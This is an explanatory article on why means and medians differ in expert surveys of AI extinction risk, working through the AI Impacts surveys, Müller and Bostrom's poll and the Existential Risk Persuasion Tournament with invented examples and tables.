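# Extreme Answers and the Gap Between Mean and Median in Expert Surveys of AI Extinction Risk

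## How one set of answers gives two headline numbers

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

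A journalist could correctly cite this survey for the claim that AI researchers put the risk at one in twenty, which is the median answer, or at about one in six, which is the mean. The two figures differ because about half of the researchers gave an answer below 10 percent, while a minority gave very high ones. The size of those high answers affects the mean but not the median, which depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it.

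Researchers survey experts about AI extinction risk because there are no past cases from which to calculate it, so estimates rely on argument and on the judgment of people who know the technology. Grace and colleagues call their respondents well placed to make educated guesses, but add that they are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. The respondents disagree widely, and whoever summarises their answers has to handle that disagreement, usually by choosing an average.

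### The terms

A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the online rationalist community, and it spread in 2023 after the release of the language model GPT-4. By September 2026 it was common in the news. For example, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, addressed the growing number of questions about p(doom).

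Surveys define "doom" differently. One questionnaire covers literal extinction before 2100. Another covers extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. In a third, respondents assume that human-level AI arrives and then estimate how bad the outcome would be. Two p(doom) figures measure the same thing only if the outcome, the deadline and the assumptions match.

The *mean* is the sum of all answers divided by their number. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if the number of respondents is even. The 95th *percentile* is the answer that 95 percent of respondents do not exceed, and the median is the 50th percentile. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the 2023 data to compare the researchers with AI systems and found that the middle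 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The 5th percentile was therefore 0 and the 95th was 70, which means that at least one researcher in twenty put the risk at zero and at least one in twenty put it at 70 percent or more.

A *share above a threshold* is the fraction of respondents who give at least a stated probability, most often 10 percent. The *upper tail* is the minority of answers far above the median, here usually those of 50 percent or more. An *extreme respondent* is someone whose answer is close to 0 or 100 percent, whether or not that answer is right. The *headline statistic* is the number that appears first in a survey's abstract, summary or press release.

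*Heaping* is the clustering of answers on round numbers. It typically happens when respondents misremember or round to a nearby multiple of 5 or 10, according to *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (2014), a statistics paper on surveys that ask people to count things. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on errors in probability judgment, reports that people also tend to give probabilities in steps of 5 or 10 percentage points. Heaping can bias an estimated average. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) gives the example of smokers, who report their cigarettes in multiples of 5, 10 or 20.

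The median usually ends up at a round number. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods reports that the 45th percentile of the 2023 answers to the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as the median. AI Impacts cites this in its defence, to show that the median would hold even if some of the least worried people had dropped out before the question. But it also means that a block of respondents answered exactly 5 percent, so quite a few people could change their answers without changing the median.

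### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten experts give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction: 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The ten numbers add up to 183.1, so the mean is 18.3 percent. Four of the ten experts, or 40 percent, give a probability of 10 percent or more.

Most of the mean comes from the two highest answers, 50 and 90, which contribute 140 of the 183.1 total points, a little over three quarters. The six lowest answers, more than half of the group, contribute 13.1 points, or about 7 percent. Without the answer of 90, the mean of the other nine would be 10.3 percent and the median would still be 5.

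Rounding works on the two statistics very unevenly here. Say that the two people at 5 percent really had 3 and 4 in mind and wrote 5 because it is a comfortable number. Without the rounding, the median would be 3.5 percent, and the mean would be 18.0 instead of 18.3. (Other samples would behave differently. In this one the rounded answers happen to sit exactly where the median falls.)

Several headlines would be true of this sample: "The median expert puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent", "Experts put the risk at 18 percent on average", and "Four in ten experts see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction". "Most experts put the risk below 10 percent" is also true. It restates the third headline, but most readers would take it as good news. Each headline leaves out something important. The median would still be 5 percent if the top four experts had all said 11 percent or all said 99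 percent. The mean of 18 percent is higher than seven of the ten answers, so it describes a typical member of the group poorly. "Four in ten" counts the expert who said 10 percent the same as the expert who said 90 percent.

The median of 5 percent is the probability of extinction given by the people in the middle when the answers are ranked. Reporting it as "five percent of experts expect extinction" is an easy mistake. To expect extinction, in the ordinary sense, is to think it more likely than not. Only one person in this sample thinks so, the one who answered 90 percent, and that person is 10 percent of the group. The people whose answers set the median think extinction will probably not happen. It would also be wrong to write that "experts agree that the risk is 5 percent", since only two of them gave that answer.

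Other ways of averaging would produce further numbers from the same ten answers, but published surveys of AI risk have mostly used these.

### Medians at Oxford in 2008

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists about the future of the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that one question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Because Michie collected words rather than probabilities, the answers couldn't be averaged and were reported as shares of respondents.

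Numerical estimates began with the Global Catastrophic Risks conference, hosted on 17–20 July 2008 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave the participants, who were not mainly AI researchers, an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The event page, Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), describes scholars from many disciplines and a programme ranging from nuclear terrorism and supernovae to pandemics and nanotechnology.

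The median answer for human extinction through superintelligent AI was 5 percent, tied with molecular nanotech weapons for the highest on the list and ahead of all wars together (4 percent), the worst engineered pandemic (2 percent) and nuclear war (1 percent). For extinction from any cause, the median was 19 percent. The medians for superintelligent AI were 10 percent for at least a million deaths, 5 percent for at least a billion, and 5 percent again for extinction. For wars, the same three figures were 98, 30 and 4 percent. Participants seem to have thought that a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone, though the medians for separate questions may come from different people.

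Every summary figure in the report is a median. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots with a bar at the median, which shows that people disagreed, but the text doesn't quantify how much. The text also doesn't give the number of respondents, which makes it hard to judge how reliable a median of 5 percent is.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise caution about their results, partly because they left out blank answers. Some participants may have left a box empty because they thought the probability was zero, and leaving out these answers can raise the median as well as the mean. Adding two such people to the invented sample, each with a true answer of 0, lowers its median from 5 to 3.5 percent and its mean from 18.3 to 15.3 percent.

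### Medians and means in 2012–13

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013: participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88 replied), participants of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (72 of 111), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250), and the 100 most cited authors in AI (29 replied). In total, 170 of 549 people replied, or 31 percent. The questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

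Some people refused on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the first of these conferences, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that many such sceptics might not have responded, so they pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but three answers are too few to show much.

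For dates and for the speed of later progress the paper prints both averages. For the good or bad outcome it prints only one.

| Question (all 170 respondents) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 2036 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2040 | 2081 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2075 | 2183 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that | 10% | 19% |
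| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | 75% | 62% |
| Long-run impact "on balance bad" | not given | 13% |
| Long-run impact "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | not given | 18% |

The median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the mean was 41 years later. Müller and Bostrom attribute the gap to outliers, which can occur only on the late side. The menu of years ran from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be at most 28 years earlier than 2040 but almost 3,000 years later. Among some 160 answers, changing a single one from 2040 to 5000 raises the mean by about 18 years but leaves the median about the same.

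Respondents could also tick a box marked "never". Seven did so for the 50 percent question and 28 for the 90 percent question, and the published averages exclude them. A mean has to exclude them because "never" is not a number, but a median could have included them by ranking "never" after every date. Including the 28 would make the median for the 90 percent question later than the published 2075, so that date probably makes the whole group look more confident than it was.

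In the last pair of figures, for superintelligence within 30 years, the mean (62 percent) is *lower* than the median (75 percent). The mechanism is the same. With the median at 75, answers can be at most 25 points above it but up to 75 points below, and evidently many were far below. In most questions about extinction, the mean is higher than the median because the median is close to zero, so answers can be much further above it than below. The mean is not always the more alarming number. For dates, the median was more alarming, if an early arrival is what alarms people.

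For the question about impact, respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". According to the note under this table, the percentages are means, "not medians as in the other tables". Müller and Bostrom do not say why they switched, but means have an arithmetical advantage. If everyone's five numbers add up to 100, the five means do too (24, 28, 17, 13 and 18 here), whereas the medians may not. For example, if three people put all their probability on good, neutral and bad respectively, each of those outcomes has a mean of 33 percent and a median of zero.

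The overall mean of 18 percent for existential catastrophe combines groups with very different averages. The mean was 24 percent among the AGI conference participants and 18 percent among the philosophers and theorists, but 8 percent among the most cited authors and 6 percent in the Greek association. The AGI participants sent in 72 of the 170 replies, so a different mix of invitations would have changed the overall mean even if each group's opinions had stayed the same.

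The abstract uses the median for dates, with even odds around 2040 to 2050, but means for harm. It says experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result, which is the sum of two means, 13 percent and 18 percent, and only the 18 percent refers to existential catastrophe. Someone who reads only the abstract can't tell that the statistic has changed. The even-odds date would have been 2081 if the abstract had used means throughout. Using only medians would have kept the date the same and very likely lowered the figure for harm, since on a nearly identical question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

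## The AI Impacts surveys: a fixed median and a changing upper tail

AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same question about "extremely bad" outcomes in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The median answer was 5 percent each time, but the mean was 9 percent in 2016, 14 percent in 2022 and 9 percent in 2023. Since 2022 the survey has also included direct questions about extinction, and most of these have higher means, up to about 20 percent.

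### Who answered

The 2016 survey went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 352 people replied. The 2022 survey drew on the same conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers took all the authors from 2021, left a random half to another team's survey, and wrote to about 4,271 of the rest. They received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that they experimented with payments and ended at $50 per person.

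For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent. Before the main mailing, the researchers offered $50 to 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing.

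Few respondents saw the whole questionnaire. In 2023 nearly everyone got the question about extremely bad outcomes, and towards the end the software randomly assigned each person one of three direct questions about extinction. About half got the basic version and about a quarter got each of the other two. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. In 2022 only 149 people answered one direct question and 162 another, so that year's results are much less precise.

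Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". No round from 2016 to 2023 had exactly 1,580 respondents.

### The wording

In the question that AI Impacts has used since 2016, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. AI Impacts defines this as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good" (e.g. fast-growing human flourishing), "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

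The direct questions have one blank each, and respondents don't have to assume that such machines will exist. In the basic version, they give the probability that "future AI advances" will lead to extinction or to permanent, severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the basic one.

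None of these measures literal extinction alone. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment or other very bad outcomes. Some respondents mentioned these other outcomes in their written comments.

### What a mean and a median imply together

The preprint by Grace and colleagues has a table of results for the direct questions. It includes the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, and the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

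| Direct question | Year | N | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% | 19 |
| Basic version | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 19 |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% | 29 |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 29 |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 19.9 |

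Every standard deviation in the table is larger than the mean beside it. Because no answer can be below zero, some answers in each case must be more than twice the mean.

A median of 5 percent is compatible with a mean anywhere from about 2.5 percent, if half the group answered 0 and the other half 5, to about 52.5 percent, if half answered 5 and the other half 100. Knowing the mean as well lets us calculate a minimum for the upper half's average answer. In the basic version for 2023, the mean was 16.2 percent. Nobody in the lower half answered more than 5 percent, so that half contributes at most 2.5 points to the mean. The upper half must contribute at least 13.7 points, or about 85 percent of the mean. Because these people make up half of the sample, their average answer is at least 27.4 percent.

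The same argument works for any survey that reports both a mean, *m*, and a median, *d*. The upper half of the answers averages at least 2*m* − *d* and contributes at least the fraction 1 − *d*/(2*m*) of the mean. For the version with a 100-year deadline, the upper half averages at least 24 percent and contributes at least 83 percent of the mean. For loss of control, it averages at least 29 percent and contributes at least 74 percent.

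These are minimum values, because they assume that everyone in the lower half answered exactly the median. In the basic version, the interquartile range is 19 points and the 25th percentile must lie between 0 and 5, so the 75th lies between 19 and 24. Given how people round, the two percentiles are probably 1 and 20. If so, the lowest three quarters of respondents add at most 6.5 points to the mean, while the top quarter adds at least 9.7 points, or 60 percent of the mean, with an average answer of at least 39 percent. Kauk's 95th percentile for the 2023 data is 70, so the top twentieth of respondents adds at least 3.5 points, more than the whole lower half.

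So the mean depends heavily on a fairly small group. The median has a less obvious weakness, which is that a small difference in answers can double it. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, 47 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more for the basic version of the question, and 51 percent did so for loss of control. This four-point difference is enough to put one median at 5 percent and the other at 10, since few people choose a number in between. The means, 16.2 and 19.4 percent, differ by only a fifth. Anyone who saw only the medians would conclude that researchers think loss of control is twice as dangerous as AI in general.

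(In the body of both versions of the paper these are shares of people who gave "greater than" a 10 percent chance, while both abstracts have "at least". The abstracts must be right. If 51 percent had given more than 10 percent, the median for loss of control would be above 10.)

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the loss-of-control question had the higher mean and median in both years. In its 2022 report, AI Impacts offered two explanations. The difference could be due to chance, because different people answered the two versions. Respondents may also have used the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture, which can make a specific story seem more probable than a general one.

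In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 points, which could reasonably be attributed to chance because it was less than twice the standard error of 2.7 (the typical size of a difference due to sampling alone). In 2023 they differed by 3.2 points with a standard error of only 1.2, which is hard to attribute to chance. Naming a mechanism seems to lead respondents to give higher answers.

The 100-year deadline had a smaller effect, and whether it had any depends on the statistic. The median stayed at 5 percent. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower than in the basic version, which could be chance. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more fell from 47 to 41 percent, and a drop that large would be unusual if the deadline made no difference.

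### More very high answers between 2016 and 2022

The question with five outcomes is the only one that covers all three rounds. These are the results for "extremely bad":

| Round | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more | Share at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 9% | – | 3% |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 9% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | – |

In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts drew each respondent as a thin column, coloured by outcome and sorted by the probability given to the worst outcome. According to the post, the most notable change since 2016 was "the new big black bar of doom at the end", which represents people who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 50 percent or more. Their share rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. These groups are small, at most eleven people in 2016 and about fifty in 2022, but the increase in share is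 about four times its standard error.

An answer that rose from, say, 10 to 60 percent would not change the median. The mean did rise, by 5 points, and the very high answers can explain most of the increase. If the people who answered 50 percent or more gave 70 percent on average in both years, they would have added 2.1 points to the mean in 2016 and 6.3 points in 2022, which accounts for 4.2 of the 5 points.

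At the other end, a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0. Another 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more. The remaining 27 percent answered between the two, and the median of 5 percent falls in this group.

For "extremely good" outcomes, by contrast, the median changed more than the mean. Between 2016 and 2022, the median fell by half, from 20 to 10 percent, while the mean fell only from 27 to 24 percent. From the same answers, a reader who looked only at the medians would conclude that AI researchers had lost half of their optimism and were no more afraid than before, while one who looked only at the means would conclude that their optimism had hardly changed and their fear had grown by half.

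The median may also have stayed at 5 percent partly because the question's wording stayed the same. In 2019 another team, Zhang and colleagues, asked authors from the same two conferences a similar but reworded question, and the median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 2 percent, according to AI Impacts' 2022 report.

### Two means from the same people in 2023

In 2023 the median was 5 percent for both the "extremely bad" outcome and the basic direct question, but the mean was 9 percent for the first and 16.2 percent for the second. A writer reporting the survey's average p(doom) can therefore use either mean, though one is nearly double the other.

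Several explanations for the gap fail. A difference between the two groups of people can't explain it, since nearly everyone answered the question with five outcomes and a random half of them also got the basic one. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist should make the first figure higher, because it excludes the case where such machines never arrive. The outcome also looks at least as broad, since extinction is only an example of something extremely bad, though some people may have counted permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad".

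The question format is a more likely explanation. Someone who has no idea might write 50 in a single blank, but 20 in each of five blanks that must add up to 100. And anyone who wants to put 60 percent on disaster can see that this leaves only 40 percent for everything else. Effects like these would lower the highest answers but leave answers of 2 or 5 percent unchanged.

In the 2023 data, the two questions have equal medians and fairly close shares of answers at 10 percent or more (38 and 47 percent), but the higher answers differ a great deal. Only one respondent in ten put 25 percent or more on an extremely bad outcome. On the direct question, about one in four gave 20 percent or more, and one in twenty gave at least 70 percent.

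However, the format was the same in 2022, when the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 14 percent, close to the 15.7 percent for the basic direct question. A format effect of seven points should have appeared then too. The 15.7 percent figure comes from only 149 people and has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true gap that year may have been about five points. Even so, the format would probably not account for all seven points.

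Something else must have lowered the answers about extremely bad outcomes between 2022 and 2023 without lowering the answers about extinction. A new question may be the cause. About half of the 2023 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, which might have made them think about moderate harms. But if the question affected only that half, their mean would have had to fall from 14 to about 4 percent to bring the overall mean down to 9 percent, which would be a large effect for a list of scenarios.

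Dropouts could also have inflated the 2022 mean if the less worried people left early. Only 73 percent of respondents finished the survey that year, compared with 95 percent in 2023. But dropouts should also have inflated the 2022 means for the direct questions, and those means barely changed in 2023. Grace and colleagues call the shift slight and don't offer a cause.

### The statistics that AI Impacts puts first

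The summary of the 2022 round opens with the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence. Its second point, on risk, starts with the median for extremely bad outcomes, 5 percent, followed by the shares of respondents who answered 10 percent or more (48 percent) and zero (25 percent). The means appear further down the page. For the direct questions about extinction, the page has only the medians. The 2022 means for those questions, 15.7 and 20.5 percent, are in the preprint released in January 2024.

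That preprint's abstract contains neither a mean nor a median for extinction. Instead, Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The lower figure is for extremely bad outcomes and the higher one for loss of control. A table later in the paper lists means and medians side by side, but the journal version has a chart in its place, so readers need the preprint to find the exact mean of 16.2 percent. The blog post that announced the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), opens with the dates by which researchers expect human-level AI. By October 2025, Grace was calling the 5 percent median "the headline result" in the FAQ.

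AI Impacts doesn't explain in any of these places why it prefers medians and shares to means when it writes about extinction. A likely motive appears in the FAQ, where Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and that the survey disproves this. A median of 5 percent is enough for that purpose, since it means that at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, and a few alarmed people could not have produced that result.

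AI Impacts uses a mean for dates. It averaged respondents' probabilities for each year to get its forecast of a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Tom Adamczewski, a software developer and researcher, reanalysed these data for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He switched to the median, but only because it gives the same result whether taken over probabilities or over years. He calls the mean a reasonable option and has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

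His tables show how far apart the mean and median can be. Respondents who were asked for the probability that machines will be able to do every human job within 20 years gave a mean of 12.3 percent and a median of 2 percent. Others were asked how many years it will be until there is a 10 percent chance of this, and their median answer was 40 years while their mean was about 508,000. AI Impacts had entered "never" as 100 million years, and one such answer in 200 is enough to produce a mean of that size. The gap can't be nearly as large on the extinction questions, because no answer can exceed 100 percent.

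### Objections to the survey

After the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

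Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had not answered her invitation to take the survey. She suspected that it attracts people who get less email, who tend to be more junior, and people who are "keen to have their voices heard". She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

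Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair, but it applies to the question with five outcomes. The direct questions don't include the assumption, and researchers gave higher answers to them on average in 2023. The loss-of-control version partly addresses van Erven's complaint by naming a general mechanism, and it produced the highest answers. These comparisons don't prove that the wording is neutral, but they suggest that rewriting the questions to meet the two objections wouldn't necessarily lower the answers.

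Mitchell's objection is about who responds, and it's harder to answer because 85 percent of those contacted did not take part. A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* similarly argued that many researchers are not concerned about AI risk and may not have opened the survey.

Grace's FAQ is largely a reply to this kind of criticism. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 15 percent of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Once people had started, nearly all finished, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Grace also thinks it unlikely that people write "5%" when they mean a far smaller number.

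Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as invitees in general, so Mitchell was right that established researchers tend to skip the survey. But their lower participation made little difference to the answers. Of all respondents, 57.8 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59 percent of those with at least 1,000 citations.

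Long experience made more of a difference. The share answering 5 percent or higher was 51.4 percent among people with ten or more years in their current field and 48 percent among those with twenty or more. The median in the latter group was therefore slightly below 5 percent.

Some of the imbalances work in the opposite direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were underrepresented because they were less likely to respond. Their median answer to the direct questions was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

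Grace's strongest evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI. Their median for the direct questions was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9 percent among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal". Only 10.3 percent of respondents chose "a great deal", and Grace takes this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community.

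This is good evidence for the median. It shows that over-participation by worried people did not create the 5 percent.

### The same check for the mean

The preprint, the journal version and the FAQ all omit the mean for people who had thought little about the topic. It can't be inferred from the medians of 5 and 9 percent, because a group with a median of 5 percent can have a mean of 8 or 20 percent. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data online, so anyone could calculate the missing mean.

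Both versions of the paper have a table comparing respondents by how much they had thought about the topic, but it must contain an error and is no guide to how the mean would change. It shows that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. If that were right, the most engaged respondents would be very different from the rest and would contribute much of the overall mean. But the next table gives a median of 5 percent for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71 percent of them were above 10. The figures also conflict with the overall result. The two groups had 1,113 and 621 members, so 71 and 34 percent of them make about 1,000 people. That is nearly all of the 38 percent of 2,704 respondents who gave 10 percent or more, leaving almost nobody from the group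 that had given the topic a moderate amount of thought.

A hypothetical example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose that one in ten respondents to the basic 2023 question gave very high answers, averaging 70 percent. They would account for 7 points of the 16.2 percent mean, and everyone else would average 10.2 percent. Suppose also that these people were twice as likely to take part as other researchers. Correcting for this by counting each of them as half a person would lower the mean from 16.2 to about 13.4 percent.

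Removing half of the top tenth of answers would not change the median. The middle of the corrected sample would be at the 47.5th percentile of the original, and for the direct questions even the 45th percentile was 5 percent. Correcting a bias of this size would lower the mean by almost three points, but the checks AI Impacts has published on the median would not detect the bias.

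## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: answers from zero to near certainty

Researchers spend about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey and answer it alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran a much longer exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 participants forecast disasters online, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts, estimates that participants typically spent dozens of hours each. Their answers on AI extinction still ranged from exactly zero to about 92 percent.

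### How the tournament worked

Eighty of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions such as foreign elections or the price of gold. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

Neither group was a random sample. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite figures from the full report. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that experts who sign up for months of debate about the end of the world are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could cause it. This is a guess, but with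 half the experts dropping out, those who remained could easily have been unrepresentative in this way.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each had both superforecasters and experts. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage, which came to more than five million words.

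The tournament had 59 questions. All participants had to answer the central ones, including how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. This outcome is narrower than the one in the AI Impacts survey, which also includes permanent disempowerment. A separate question covered catastrophe, defined as AI killing at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

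Forecasters cannot be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute used other incentives. It held money in escrow for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and offered prizes for persuasive written reasoning. For the distant questions, it paid people for predicting other participants' answers, which it calls "intersubjective accuracy". Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. Their lower estimates may reflect good judgment. But people often assume that others think as they do, and in a group where most answers are low, this habit hurts the accuracy of worried participants more than that of others.

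Participants in the tournament mostly failed to persuade each other. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreement and "minimal convergence of beliefs". In a later project, the institute picked 22 people for their opposing opinions and had them work on AI risk for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. The worried side put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptical side at 0.1 percent, and neither changed its estimate much. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried side gave 40 percent and the sceptical side 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was apparently about when AI will become dangerous, so someone who gives a low risk by 2100 may still expect trouble later.

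### The medians, and a slip in reporting them

| Median probability of AI-caused extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| General public (separate survey) | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| *AI experts minus superforecasters, in percentage points* | *0.02* | *1.07* | *2.62* |
| *AI experts divided by superforecasters* | *200* | *37* | *8* |

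The roughly 15 general experts on existential risk gave the highest median for 2100, 4.75 percent. Both that group and the group of 29 AI experts were small enough that a few different recruits could have changed the median.

The institute's announcement leads with the risk of extinction from any cause, which the median expert put at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. In the podcast interview, Karger introduces the same 6 percent as "averaged across all of the experts", which most listeners would take to be a mean. Karger later gives 6 and 1 percent as the figures for AI, which were 3 and 0.38 percent earlier in the interview. These are small slips in a long interview, but if the research director can call a median an average, a journalist working from the recording is unlikely to get it right.

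Karger doubts that the experts were just more alarmed by everything. For extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical medians of about 0.004 percent. Forecasters can base estimates of these risks on the historical record. However, people who gave high answers for AI also tended to give high answers for nuclear war and biological risks, so the upper tail for AI partly consists of people who think the world is fragile in general.

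### Individual answers

Group medians hide most of the disagreement. The institute published the participants' forecasts, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyzes them, giving statistics for 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100 from experts and superforecasters together. The statistics exclude the seven answers that were exactly zero.

The analysis uses annual risks. If someone's probability of extinction by 2100 is *r*, and the risk is assumed to be the same in each of the 78 years from 2023, the annual risk is *a* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/78). The formula *r* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^78 converts an annual risk back to a probability of extinction by 2100.

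| 156 non-zero answers | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.28 × 10⁻¹³ | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | 1.21 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 in a million |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |
| Mean | 0.120% | between about 4% and 9% |

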